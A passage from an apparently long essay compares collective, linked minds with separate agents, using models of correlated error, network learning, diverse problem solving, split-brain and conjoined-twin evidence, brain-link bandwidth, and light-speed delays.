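A similar calculation applies to opinions. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several agents make together because they share information, training or design. Suppose *n* minds estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For fully independent minds it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group is worth this many independent opinions:

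*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

One hundred minds with *r* = 0.3 therefore count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent minds. Adding more minds barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 100 minds count as | A million minds count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Variety can help far more than numbers. Suppose the hundred minds came from two unrelated families of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each family and none between them. They would count as about 6.4 independent opinions, nearly twice as many as a million minds from one family would.

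The formula assumes that all the minds are equally accurate and that the group averages their estimates. Its result depends on how alike their errors are, not on whether the minds are joined. Separate people who learned from the same textbook may have highly correlated errors, and so may AI models trained on similar text. A collective mind would be worse off only if its links made its units' errors more alike.

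### Learning from one another too quickly

Links between agents could spread a belief before anyone has tested the alternatives. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend to do more and more of it. March thought this made them effective in the short run but could destroy them in the long run.

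In his first model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about some of these facts and no belief about the others. Their organisation has a shared code of beliefs, which starts blank. In each period, people change some of their beliefs to match the code, while the code moves towards the majority view among the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not they are right.

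The organisation had the most accurate beliefs when the code changed quickly but people were slow to adopt it. Somebody who adopts the code at once usually gains, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can improve only by incorporating beliefs that differ from it, and fast learners soon stop holding any. For the same average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform population. Fast learners got most of the benefit from improvements that came mostly from slow learners, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly.

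March then gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With a fixed membership, the code became more accurate for a while and then decayed to no better than chance, because everyone already agreed and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced 10% of the members in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but some of them disagreed with the code in useful ways.

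This is a problem for Shulman's superorganisms, which would replace their members only with copies of a tested template. March observed that turnover would produce much less exploration if the recruits already held beliefs close to the code. Restoring a trusted template would keep a group loyal but would not bring in the variety that kept March's organisation accurate.

The model also exaggerates the danger of agreement, because nobody in it ever observes reality. People learn only from the code, and the code is updated only from people's beliefs, so a fixed group that has abandoned a true belief cannot rediscover it. A collective mind with its own laboratories could test the belief by experiment. The model does not support isolation either, since people in it learn nothing on their own. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of March's simulation, stresses his often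 overlooked insight that a well-organised group can learn even where its members could not learn alone.

Even scientists who run experiments can agree too soon. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get slightly discouraging results. If all four researchers see these results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now favor the old treatment, and because working on it provides no information about the new one, they never find out that they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would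 have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman simulated larger groups facing the same choice. In a *cycle*, each researcher saw the results of two neighbours, and in a *complete network*, everyone saw everything. Over 10,000 runs of each arrangement, cycles settled on the better treatment more often, but complete networks settled on an answer much sooner. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six members, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of the network's shape, and networks with fewer links did better.

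Medicine has a case of this kind. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. He had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers for about twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall took it up and eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right. Palmer's study did so much damage because nearly everyone in the field knew about it and found it convincing. However, these were separate people communicating in the ordinary way, and being separate did not guarantee a dissenter a hearing. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

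The advantage of sparse links shrinks when the treatments differ more or the group is larger. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. For ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished when it worked 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of runs, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network took 20.

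A collective of thousands or millions of minds would be much closer in size to the large groups than to the small ones. On most questions it would lose almost nothing by sharing every result, and it could be far quicker than its rivals. Sparse links would still help where evidence is scarce and the alternatives are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that groups in that position have better remedies than ignoring good data, such as requiring more evidence before they reject a theory, or having some members keep testing an unpopular one. In all the models they discuss, though, a group needs some diversity of belief for a while before it agrees.

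### Rugged problems and copies of the best

Many problems have thousands of possible solutions. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which each point is a solution and its height is how well that solution works. On a smooth landscape, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the highest peak. A rugged landscape also has many lower peaks, and a walker on top of one can't improve by taking a small step. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews this research and concludes that diverse search helps on difficult problems but adds little on easy ones, which people can solve alone.

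David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, put 100 simulated agents on a rugged landscape. Each agent copied the best solution among its contacts if it was better than its own. Otherwise the agent tried a small random change and kept it if it helped. Well-connected groups did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but their agents all copied the same decent solution and got stuck on it, so poorly connected groups did better in the long run.

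This result depends on every agent copying the best solution it can see. *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, 2016) found that well-connected groups did better when agents instead copied the most common solution among their contacts. In one laboratory experiment with human participants, *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that dense clusters of contacts encouraged people to gather more diverse information but discouraged them from proposing diverse theories.

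A landscape can also represent differences in how people think. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page arranged 2,000 random numbers in a ring and gave each simulated agent three step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent looked ahead by those distances and moved whenever it found a higher number. When it got stuck, the next member of its team took over from the same place. Teams of randomly picked agents did slightly better on average than teams of the best individual performers, because the best performers used similar steps and got stuck in similar places.

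Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that no agent can always find the best solution alone, but that whenever the group reaches any other solution, some agent can improve on it. It also assumes a population large enough to include many copies of every type of agent. A large enough random team will then almost certainly contain every useful type, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution. A team of the best performers will consist of copies of the single best agent, so it stops wherever that agent stops.

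The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem was true only with a further condition, and that even then its conclusion added almost nothing to its assumptions. If somebody in the random team can always improve the solution, the team will obviously find the best one. She attributed the result of the simulation to the well-known benefits of randomness in search, not to diversity. Her criticism rules out using the theorem as a general proof that diverse groups beat able ones. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the simulated advantage depended on how random the landscape was. If neighbouring solutions have similar values, skill on one problem carries over to another, and choosing the best performers makes more sense.

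Yet the trivial part of the theorem is what matters for collective minds. If ten copies of the best problem solver start in the same place and search in the same way, nine of them contribute nothing. Hanson made a related objection to superorganisms built from a single template. Copies could avoid the problem by starting from different places, making random choices or learning different methods. But they would still share the original mind's blind spots, so they would have to deliberately create the variety that a group of strangers already has.

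### Who decides what to try

Discovery also depends on who can approve an attempt. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of combining fallible judges. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both the junior and senior judges approve it. In a *polyarchy*, either judge can approve a project alone, so someone turned down by one can try the other.

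Suppose each of two judges approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A hierarchy needs both judges to approve, so it approves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the good projects. A polyarchy rejects a good project only if both judges do, so it approves 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, independent judges | 49% | 9% |
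| Polyarchy, independent judges | 91% | 51% |
| Either one, if the judges always agree | 70% | 30% |

Whether a polyarchy or a hierarchy does better depends on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. If half of all proposals are good, a good project gains ten units and a bad one loses one, the polyarchy gains 4.3 units per proposal and the hierarchy 2.4. If instead a good project gains one unit and a bad one loses ten, the polyarchy loses 2.1 units per proposal and the hierarchy only 0.2. A world of separate agents resembles a polyarchy, which is an advantage in the search for new medicines but a danger in work with deadly viruses.

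Two features of the model limit what it implies about merged minds. Its judges only say yes or no, whereas linked minds could examine each other's reasons and reach a better decision than either would alone. The two arrangements also differ only if the judges can disagree, so if the link makes the minds always agree, the second judgment adds nothing and the difference disappears.

Competition adds another reason to take risks. March also modelled organisations that compete to come first, with each performance drawn at random from a normal distribution. With one rival, only the average matters. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average doesn't matter at all. March concluded that several independent projects might have an advantage over a single coordinated effort even if their average result was worse. The best of ten independent draws is on average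 about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a coordinated project would have to beat a typical independent one by that much to match it. This comparison assumes that only the best result counts and that splitting the budget ten ways doesn't ruin the projects.

This gives a world of many separate minds a good chance of producing the next breakthrough, even if a collective is better at most things. It doesn't help them much in a market where wealth compounds, because a lineage's growth there depends on its average returns. A separate inventor who makes a discovery first also has to keep it from the collective long enough to profit from it.

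### Knowledge on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for leaving decisions to separate agents. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular times and places. A shipper may know of a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent may know of a temporary opportunity. No single mind has all these facts, and a central planner can't collect them as statistics without losing the details that make them useful. Prices solve the problem by giving people only the information they need. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people who use tin economise, although most never learn what happened.

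Hayek was writing about minds that communicate through words and prices. His argument would be considerably weaker for a collective mind that could transmit the shipper's knowledge directly. Such a mind could use details that no statistical table would contain, and its units would have no reason to lie about them. But it would still have to decide which of a billion changing facts deserved attention, and by the time a central part had considered them all, many would be out of date. A large collective might do better to let the unit nearest the steamer decide, and it might use something like prices to coordinate these decisions.

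The other part of his argument doesn't depend on communication. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), Hayek argued that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know, such as which goods people want and who can make them most cheaply. Linked minds could share what any of them had discovered, but they would still have to try things to discover more. Applied to linked minds, Hayek's argument therefore supports experiments by many agents, whoever owns them.

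Direct transmission would also prevent *information cascades*, in which separate agents who can see what others decide, but not why, copy those decisions and ignore what they know themselves. Zollman describes a game in which players take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first player draws two red and one blue, she says "red". The second draws one red and two blue. She knows that the first must have drawn at least two reds, so her evidence is either balanced or favours red, and she says "red" too. The third and fourth also draw one red and two blue, reason in much the same way and say "red". Together the four have drawn seven blue marbles and five red, so their combined evidence favours blue, but they have all said "red".

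Four linked minds could count the marbles, so richer communication within a group does not always make its members' errors more alike. The effect depends on whether members share evidence or only conclusions, and on whether the group keeps collecting evidence after it has formed an opinion.

### A collective that divides its own work

A collective mind could in principle run many independent attempts inside itself, gaining the benefits of parallel search while remaining one mind. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet, somebody suggested that such a mind might use several separate algorithms to protect itself against its own flaws. Sandberg answered, "Isn't this why we want to have individuals?" 'gene, replying to Sandberg, added that fetching a copy from a distant part of the system might require too much signalling.

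The models largely support the idea. Rosenstock and colleagues describe simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes tried the option that looked worse. Sparsely connected groups got better results when agents rarely did this, but fully connected groups did better when agents did it often, because the exploring agents kept producing evidence that everyone could use. A collective could therefore keep all its links and assign some units to explore.

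A collective might even explore more than separate agents would. Zollman points out that exploration is a public good in these models, because whoever tries an unpromising option bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. Agents acting alone may therefore explore too little. March's slow learners had the same problem. The units of a collective would not need a selfish reason to try unpromising options.

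A collective may also have an advantage in timing, because groups benefit from disagreement only until the evidence is good enough to settle the question. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that mechanisms that keep a scientific community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Stubborn scientists may hold out for decades, but a collective could separate its units while a question was open and reunite them once it was settled.

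To get these benefits, a collective would have to preserve some features of separate agents. The most obvious is isolation, which helps when early results can mislead everyone. In Zollman's example, the most optimistic researcher carries on only because she hasn't heard about her colleague's bad result. A collective whose units share everything automatically would need a way to close the links between them and keep those links closed.

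The collective would also have to let some of its units hold beliefs that the majority thinks are probably false, and act on them. Isolating units is of little use if they all start with the same opinion, or if the collective corrects them as soon as they differ from the rest.

Separate budgets are the hardest to preserve. An unpopular project needs time, energy and equipment, and if one central process decides who gets them, the collective is a hierarchy however much its units disagree. It would also be prone to the bias March described, favoring established methods over experiments because their returns are usually quicker and more reliable. The collective could promise not to withdraw a unit's budget, but this would protect the unit only if the collective were unable to break the promise, or at least very reluctant to. Separate agents don't need such a promise, because an inventor who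 owns her workshop can keep using it when others doubt her idea.

Suppose a collective runs all ten laboratories and each still has a 20% chance of success overall, but there is a 10% chance that an assumption they all share is wrong and makes every attempt fail. If the assumption is right, each laboratory has a 22% chance. Overall, the collective finds a cure about 83% of the time, compared with 89% for independent laboratories. If there is a 50% chance that the assumption is wrong, the collective succeeds only about 50% of the time, and a thousand more laboratories could not raise that above 50%. Separate agents have shared assumptions too, as the history of ulcers shows, so the comparison depends on which group has fewer of them.

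Shulman's training experiments are a modest version of internal search, but all the copies would derive from one person, and the group would judge them by one standard. A single standard works well when success is easy to measure, as with speed at a routine job, but less well when the group doesn't know what a good result would look like. In that case, a mistaken standard would reject the right answer every time it appeared.

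If a collective protected isolation, dissent and separate budgets, whether it was still one mind would depend on how separate its units became. On Danaher and Petersen's scales, isolated units would have almost no phenomenological unity while they worked apart. They would also lose some rational unity, since they would no longer share beliefs or deliberate together, though they could keep the same ultimate goals. Separating briefly to work on a single problem would not change much, since a person can also consider incompatible ideas without becoming two people. But if the units spent most of their time apart, controlled their own resources and could refuse to rejoin, they would be distinct agents with a common purpose, like the members of a research institute.

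The collective would also have to bring the separated units back, and their values could drift during a long separation. The units with the most original ideas might be the ones that had changed most. The collective would then have to choose between forcing them to rejoin, at some risk to its own goals, and bargaining with them as outsiders.

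## What it would take to join minds: brains, bandwidth and distance

A collective that separates its units and later reunites them needs a link it can disconnect and reconnect. Nobody has built one between two human minds, but surgeons have cut the natural link inside a single brain. The brain's two hemispheres communicate mainly through the *corpus callosum*, a bundle of nerve fibres, and cutting it can relieve severe epilepsy. Patients who have had this operation provide the best evidence on how much communication a single mind needs.

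### One brain cut in two

Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left can speak. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. If the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog", but draws a fire with the left hand. Each hemisphere has understood its own word, but the patient never mentions a hot dog.

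Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began such experiments in the 1960s, and many scientists came to believe that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates, implies the same. According to *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the callosum replaces one large conscious system with two smaller ones, which still share a little information through deeper parts of the brain.

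Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged this view in *Split brain* after extensive tests of two patients. Neither could compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the field, and did far better than chance at saying where and what it was, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. This was also true when they were confident of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

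Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres might be giving each other cues. One hemisphere could learn from a tiny movement of the eyes or face where the other had seen something, or which of a few familiar objects it had seen. In that case, two minds would be cooperating so smoothly that they looked like one.

Researchers from both sides then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that patients can combine some information across the divide, such as whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. Besides cueing, they considered two explanations, which could both be true: connections deeper in the brain survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. They also agreed that the evidence could not settle whether a patient has one consciousness or two. There might be two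 agents who coordinate their actions, or one agent with a poorly integrated experience, like somebody watching a film with the sound out of sync.

The newer results of Bekir and colleagues favour the older account of behaviour. They tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum, and all three had trouble when one hemisphere needed information from the other. One woman was touched on a finger and had to point to the same place on her other hand. She was right in 4 of 30 trials, but in all 26 when she could answer with the touched hand. The other two patients did far fewer trials, sometimes only three. These results are evidence against unified control of action, but they can't settle how many streams of experience a patient has, because the tests measure only what people do and report. According to *hemispheric disparity theory*, a more recent proposal, two conscious processes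 overlie each other and only appear to be one.

Joining two brains would raise the same difficulty. Even if the pair acted as one and said they felt like one, observers would not know whether they had become a single conscious mind or were still two minds cooperating extremely well.

### How much of the link is enough

A fourth patient in the same study had a surprising result. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that his surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but had to stop because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about one centimetre uncut at the back. That part usually carries visual information, so the researchers expected his hemispheres to share sight and little else.

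He showed no disconnection. He matched touches across his hands in all 10 trials, and named four of the five objects he held in his left hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study of the same patients, also found that his hemispheres were fully integrated. The other three patients also had intact connections deeper in the brain, so those connections alone don't explain his recovery.

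Bekir and colleagues tested their patient about six years after his operation. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant still had partial deficits, but they had been tested within months of surgery. His brain may therefore have learned to send other kinds of information through the remaining fibres. There may also be a threshold, so that a slightly smaller remnant would not have been enough. The researchers don't know how many fibres would be needed, and they can't work it out from a single patient.

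A link between minds might therefore need only a fraction of the callosum's capacity. But the callosum is several centimetres long and contains 200 to 250 million fibres, so one centimetre of it probably still holds millions. The patient's hemispheres had also developed together and shared a full callosum until he was 22. His brain had to find a new route between hemispheres that already worked together, whereas two strangers' brains would have to learn each other's signals from the beginning.

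### Twins with a neural bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are twins conjoined at the head. Since before birth, a thin band of tissue has connected each girl's thalamus, a relay for most of the senses, to her sister's. In *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) collected observations by their family, journalists and documentary makers. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what Krista sees. Each twin can tell where somebody is touching the other and can move some of her sister's limbs. The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads.

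These observations should be treated with caution because, when Cochrane wrote, nobody had published a thorough first-hand scientific study of the twins, and television producers choose the most striking moments. To test the silent conversations, he suggested asking the twins to agree on a number between one and a thousand without speaking, and then to say it aloud at the same time. Small bodily cues would be unlikely to explain repeated success.

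Cochrane thought it very unlikely that the twins have one unified consciousness. They have different personalities, they quarrel, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Two other possibilities fit almost all of their observed behavior. Signals might cross the bridge and cause a separate experience in each girl, much as two people can each hear the same bell. Or a single experience, such as the feeling of a touch on Krista's cheek, might belong to both girls, although the rest of their experiences differ.

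Cochrane favoured the second possibility because he thinks different parts of the brain produce different conscious contents. If one part produces the feeling of the touch and both girls have access to it, they don't need a second copy. This will be less convincing to someone who believes that an experience depends on the whole state of a brain. Cochrane answers that experiences have parts with qualities of their own. For example, two people could share the experience of a D note while one heard it in a major chord and the other in a minor one.

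Even if the twins share experiences, they don't share all their wishes. Tatiana likes ketchup, and Krista, who can taste it when her sister eats, tries to stop her. Their emotions are much closer, and their mother said she had never seen one of them happy without the other. Two people joined by a bridge like theirs could therefore feel much the same thing and still disagree about what to do.

### Messages between separate brains

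Engineers have made much narrower links between people. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) describe BrainNet, a 2019 system in which three people played a game similar to Tetris. Two players watched the screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read each decision from electrical activity at the scalp and sent it over the internet. The third player, who could not see the screen, received the decisions through magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain before making a choice.

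Each sender's decision to rotate or not carries at most one bit, so the receiver got at most two bits per round of advice. The senders could have conveyed the same information by saying "yes" or "no". BrainNet showed that a message can pass between brains without speech or movement. But it sent conclusions without the reasoning behind them, which is the kind of communication that leads separate agents into information cascades.

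Devices that read speech from the brain are faster. Zohny and Savulescu cite two that produced 62 and 78 words per minute. If a word carries about ten bits, the faster one transmits 13 bits per second, which is roughly the rate of slow speech. That is an enormous gain for a paralysed person, but it offers little except privacy to two people who can already talk. These devices also only read from the brain, and writing a thought into somebody else's brain is a different problem.

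### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola thought that directly wiring two brains together would be the simplest way to join them, but not the best. They expected the joined brains to have a single focus of attention, as one brain does. Each brain would lose access to the other's knowledge if the two were later disconnected.

They preferred an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with each other. A person would first get used to the device and could then connect it to other people's. Because an exocortex would not have to work exactly like living tissue, it might support several streams of attention that drew on the same memories.

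The proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, processes information using variations of one method, so engineers would not have to imitate hundreds of different methods. When surgeons redirected young animals' visual nerves to the hearing area, that area learned to represent what the animals saw. Adults can also learn to see through a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue. But Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the adult cortex is much less adaptable. An adult who loses the area that handles colour stays colour-blind, although a small child would probably recover.

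Sotala and Valpola also assume that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex produces attention. They rely on the theory of *biased competition*, in which each area of the cortex may have several possible interpretations of its input. Signals from other areas favour one of them, until most areas represent the same object. An exocortex that followed these rules and had enough connections could also influence which interpretation is favoured, and would become part of the same process. The theory plausibly explains how areas come to agree on what to attend to, but not why attention comes with experience, which Sotala and Valpola deliberately leave aside. The dispute over split brains suggests that nobody can yet say which connections unify a consciousness.

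Sotala and Valpola's remaining assumption is that the cortex can already move information from place to place. The brain first forms long-term memories in the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, and gradually moves them to the cortex. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half learns what happened only after both have been awake together. But these parts of the brain developed together. An exocortex and a brain would have to learn what each other's signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expected to take at least days, and more likely months or years. After that, people whose devices used a standard code might be able to link quickly even if they had never met, just as strangers can talk if they know the same language.

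The most obvious obstacle is the number of connections. In 2012 Sotala and Valpola wrote that existing technology could make hundreds. One person had controlled a robotic hand through an array of 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants used 16 to 22 to let deaf people understand speech. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and they thought that merging two minds would probably take at least millions of connections. A million is about 10,000 times as many as the 96 electrodes, and the callosum has more than two million times as many.

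Sotala and Valpola called connecting brains merely a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques, which is too optimistic. The cochlear implant shows that a brain can do a great deal with a few channels, but it delivers only one sense to one person. Each of a million connections would have to reach living tissue without destroying it and carry signals that the other brain could learn to use. Sotala and Valpola also say that nobody knows what kind of merger would leave the resulting mind sane, and that an enemy might create a flawed mind to join and damage a rival collective. Software copies of brains would avoid the surgery, since a programmer could connect their simulated neurons directly, but they would still need to learn each other's signals and guard against sabotage.

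### Bits per second

Sandberg estimated how much information a link between minds would have to carry. Speech and body language convey about 10 to 100 bits per second. The corpus callosum has a theoretical capacity of about 10¹⁰ bits per second, and he thought two units would probably need about that much to be parts of one mind. If joining two minds took as many signals as running one, the link would need about 10¹⁸ bits per second.

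At 100 bits per second, two people would need more than three years to convey what the callosum could carry in one second, and at 10 bits per second, about 32 years. No improvement in how people talk could close that gap.

But a unified mind needs less than the callosum's full capacity. Sandberg pointed out that only about 5% of a set of neurons are active at any moment, so a good code might compress the signals by a factor of 10 to 100. The patient with one centimetre of callosum also needed far less than the full bundle. If he had a tenth of the fibres and the signals could be compressed a hundredfold, 10 million bits per second might be enough. That is still at least 100,000 times the rate of speech.

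Sending that much information between buildings is easy. When Sandberg wrote, mobile networks reached at most about 10 million bits per second, and he thought lasers could supply the rest. Ordinary data-centre cables now carry 10 billion bits per second. For biological brains, the main limit is how fast information can move in and out of the skull.

### Links among a thousand minds

Larger groups also have to decide who communicates with whom. If each of *N* units has a direct link to every other, the group needs *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links, or 523,776 for 1,024 units. In Sandberg's sparser network, a *hypercube*, each unit links to log₂ *N* others, so the total is (*N* log₂ *N*)/2, or 5,120 for the same 1,024 units. For about a million units (2²⁰), full connection takes about 550 billion links and the hypercube about 10.5 million.

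The hypercube needs fewer links, but units that aren't directly linked have to rely on others to relay their messages. A message between the two most distant units passes along ten links in a hypercube of 1,024 units, and twenty in one of a million. If every link had the capacity of a corpus callosum, each unit in the smaller hypercube would have to handle up to 100 billion bits per second, ten times what one hemisphere exchanges with the other. If all 1,024 units were directly linked to each other, each would have to handle about 10 trillion bits per second.

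Such a network might not produce one consciousness even if every link worked perfectly. Cochrane discusses how consciousness could be only *partially unified*, with one experience unified with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third not unified with each other. In a hypercube, each unit might likewise share experiences with its ten neighbours but share nothing directly with units on the opposite side, so there would be no point at which one mind stopped and another began.

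Sandberg also described a hierarchy in which closely linked individuals would form a "meta-individual", several of these would form a larger one, and so on. The higher levels would exchange only summaries, which need little bandwidth. This is probably the most practical design for a very large collective, but summaries leave out details that somebody may need, a problem Hayek saw in central planning. The units at the top could also become a bottleneck. And groups that know each other only through summaries are already in much the same position as separate agents who talk.

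### What distance does

Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding links, but they can't make signals travel faster than light. This limit hardly matters for minds that think at human speed. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to cover half the Earth's circumference, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 100. But emulations might run much faster than brains, which would make every delay seem longer to them. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, 67 milliseconds would feel like about 18.5 hours.

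| One-way journey at the speed of light | Real time | For a mind 1,000 times faster | For a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| Half the Earth's circumference | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 2 days | 6 years |
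| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |
| Earth to the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement, considered how close together fast minds would have to be to converse despite such delays. His 2012 essay, quoted in full in Resch's *Upload/Download* (2024), assumed that people want a reply within two subjective seconds, as on the telephone. At a millionfold speed-up, everyone in a conversation would have to be within 300 metres of everyone else. Henson imagined a hollow sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean, which would provide cooling. If each mind ran on a computer the size of a coffee cup, a single layer over the surface would hold about 28 million. If the minds ran ten times faster still, the sphere would have to be a tenth as wide and would hold only 280,000.

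Henson's limit is for conversation between separate people. A unified mind would probably need quicker exchanges, but nobody has measured how much delay it could tolerate. If its parts must receive each other's signals within a subjective time *t*, and it runs *s* times faster than a human brain, its maximum width is *ct*/*s*, where *c* is the speed of light. The next table sets *t* to a tenth of a second for close unity, one second each way for conversation, and a day for something like a postal service.

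| Thinking speed | Close unity | Conversation | A message within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30,000 km | 300,000 km | 26 billion km |
| 1,000 times faster | 30 km | 300 km | 26 million km |
| A million times faster | 30 m | 300 m | 26,000 km |

These are upper limits, because real signals are slower than light in a vacuum and may have to pass through several units. If a unified mind could tolerate a delay of only a hundredth of a second, the widths for close unity would be a tenth as large.

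The limits restrict a mind's physical size much more than its number of units. By Henson's figures, a sphere 30 metres wide would have room for about 280,000 units, far more than the number of people who work closely together in any human team. A collective that thought at human speed could cover the whole Earth, but it would be slow compared with smaller rivals, so a collective that competed on speed would have a reason to stay compact or divide.

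A mind can do some of its work slowly. A person can spend a minute trying to remember a name and remain one person, and a large collective could let its distant parts work on slow problems while a compact centre dealt with urgent ones. A distant part becomes a separate agent when it has to make important decisions before the rest can reply. For minds a million times faster than ours, that would happen even between parts much closer together than the width of a city. Two halves on opposite sides of the Earth would wait 37 subjective hours for an answer, so they could agree on policy, but each would have to handle its daily affairs alone.

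At a million times human speed, a tightly unified mind would become a federation once it was tens to hundreds of metres across. At a thousand times human speed, this would happen at tens to hundreds of kilometres, and at human speed only beyond the size of the Earth. The members of such a federation could still want the same things, particularly if they began as copies. But a branch on Mars running a million times faster than a human brain would wait between 12 and 85 subjective years for each reply, and its values could drift in that time. Around the nearest star, even a branch that thought at human speed would wait more than eight years for a reply and would have to govern itself.

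## Evidence from human groups and rival states

Nobody can yet test whether joined minds would outperform separate ones, but researchers have run many experiments that vary how much people see of each other's work to test whether more contact helps. History allows larger but rougher comparisons of a unified empire with rival states, and of large populations with isolated ones. The people in all these cases exchanged only words, numbers and goods, so the evidence applies less to minds that could share their reasoning or experiences directly.

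### Estimates by a crowd

The average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth, because their errors partly cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this still holds when people see each other's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no incentive to agree.

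When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became hardly any more accurate. The right answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate at each end before the range contained it.

A simple identity explains how a group can converge without improving:

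collective error = average individual error − diversity

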